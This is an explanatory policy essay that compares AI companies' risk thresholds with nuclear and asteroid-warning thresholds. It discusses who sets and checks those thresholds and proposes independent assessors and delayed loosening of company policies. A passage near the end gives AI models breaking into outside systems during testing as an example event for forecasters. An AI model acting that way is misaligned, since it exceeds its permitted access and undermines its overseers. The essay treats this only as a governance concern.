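A limit also needs a unit, and "per plant" has no clear equivalent for AI. If the limit applied to each company, the six that joined the White House accord could together reach six times that limit. If it applied to each model, companies could raise the total by releasing more models. A limit on the whole industry would match what the public cares about, but someone would have to divide it among the companies, including those in other countries.

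### The criticism from nuclear and defense practice

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They focus on military uses of AI and trace modern risk limits to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found technological risk analysis.

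Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should only estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. By that standard, the companies' frameworks fail regardless of their content, because the same people estimate the risk and decide to accept it, and they profit from accepting it. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" from engineering and weakening their meaning.

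Starr did propose numbers for nuclear power. He recommended an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. His design target was 1 in 100 million, which he described as a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, ten times higher, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.) Starr judged a human-made hazard against natural ones, much as Russell did decades later, and arrived at the same figure. But Starr's target was well below the natural risk, and he did not offer the comparison as a substitute for a public decision.

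Khlaaf and Myers West blame the loosening of AI thresholds on talk of an arms race with China and on "speculative" existential risks. The arms race explanation is persuasive. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the promise to pause, a year after their paper appeared. The existential risk explanation is weaker, because people who take extinction seriously have usually asked for stricter limits than those in nuclear safety. Kent's limit is a billion times stricter than the UK floor. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that the public should set the limits doesn't depend on either explanation.

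### Asteroid and AI thresholds compared

| Threshold | Unit | Who sets it | Who checks it | What it triggers | Has it changed under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN and SMPAG | Probability of impact, with size and date | Space agencies | Separate orbit centers, from shared measurements | A warning, or planning on the ground or for a mission | Same numbers in 2025 as in 2017, though SMPAG put off mission planning |
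| US search goal | Share of objects over 140 m found | Congress | NASA and outside astronomers | More searching | Deadline missed in 2020, goal kept |
| Anthropic | Abilities, and the speed of AI progress | The company | Its own leaders, and outside reviewers in some cases | Stronger safeguards and outside review, with a delay only in limited circumstances | Unilateral promise to pause dropped in February 2026 |
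| OpenAI | Abilities | The company | Its own leaders, with outside assessors since November 2026 | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Loosened in 2025 to allow for rivals' releases; monitoring tightened in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Abilities | The company | Its own staff, with outside experts where it sees fit | Safeguards and a judgment about the remaining risk | Lower thresholds added in April 2026 |
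| California's SB 53 | Deaths or damage from one incident | The state legislature | State officials | Published frameworks and incident reports | In force only since January 2026 |

Space agencies may get more money by raising an alarm, but nobody earns anything by leaving a dangerous asteroid alone. An AI company, however, earns money by deciding that its model is safe enough. Its thresholds also have greater consequences than SMPAG's. Crossing SMPAG's 1 percent threshold doesn't oblige anyone to launch a spacecraft, so the threshold has never blocked anything valuable. If it had, governments might have pressed to change it too.

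### What AI governance could copy now

Governments could copy the timing of SMPAG's decision. The space agencies chose their numbers eight years before applying them to 2024 YR4, when no one could know which asteroid or country would be involved. A body with no financial interest in AI could set a warning threshold before the next dangerous model exists. It might, for instance, have to alert governments when the estimated chance that a model will contribute within a year to an incident killing more than 50 people reaches 1 percent. The death toll would come from California's law and the 1 percent from IAWN. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable could still agree on such a rule, because it would leave that question open.

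Independent groups could also publish probabilities for the same event, as the three orbit centers do. Some of these groups already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Companies may refuse to release the underlying evidence because it would help competitors, but a probability would reveal much less. The estimates would probably differ widely at first, which would be useful to know. A harder problem is that the developer decides which assessors to admit. Regulators could choose the assessors instead, or pay them from a levy on developers.

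Disasters are too rare for assessors to test their estimates against, so they should also forecast smaller events. They might estimate the chance that a company's models will break into an outside system during testing in the next six months, or that a released model will prove much easier to misuse than its developer expected. After a few dozen forecasts, anyone could check whether events given a 10 percent chance had happened about a tenth of the time. A bad record on small incidents would be a reason to distrust the assessors, though a good one would not prove that they can predict a catastrophe.

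Companies could make their own thresholds harder to loosen. Anthropic's policy allows a new version to take effect on the day the company publishes it. If any loosening took effect only after six months, and never for a model already in training, a company couldn't loosen a threshold as a model approached it. Tightening could still take effect at once, as it did at OpenAI in August. The rule might push a company to choose lenient thresholds at the start, which is another reason for someone else to choose them.
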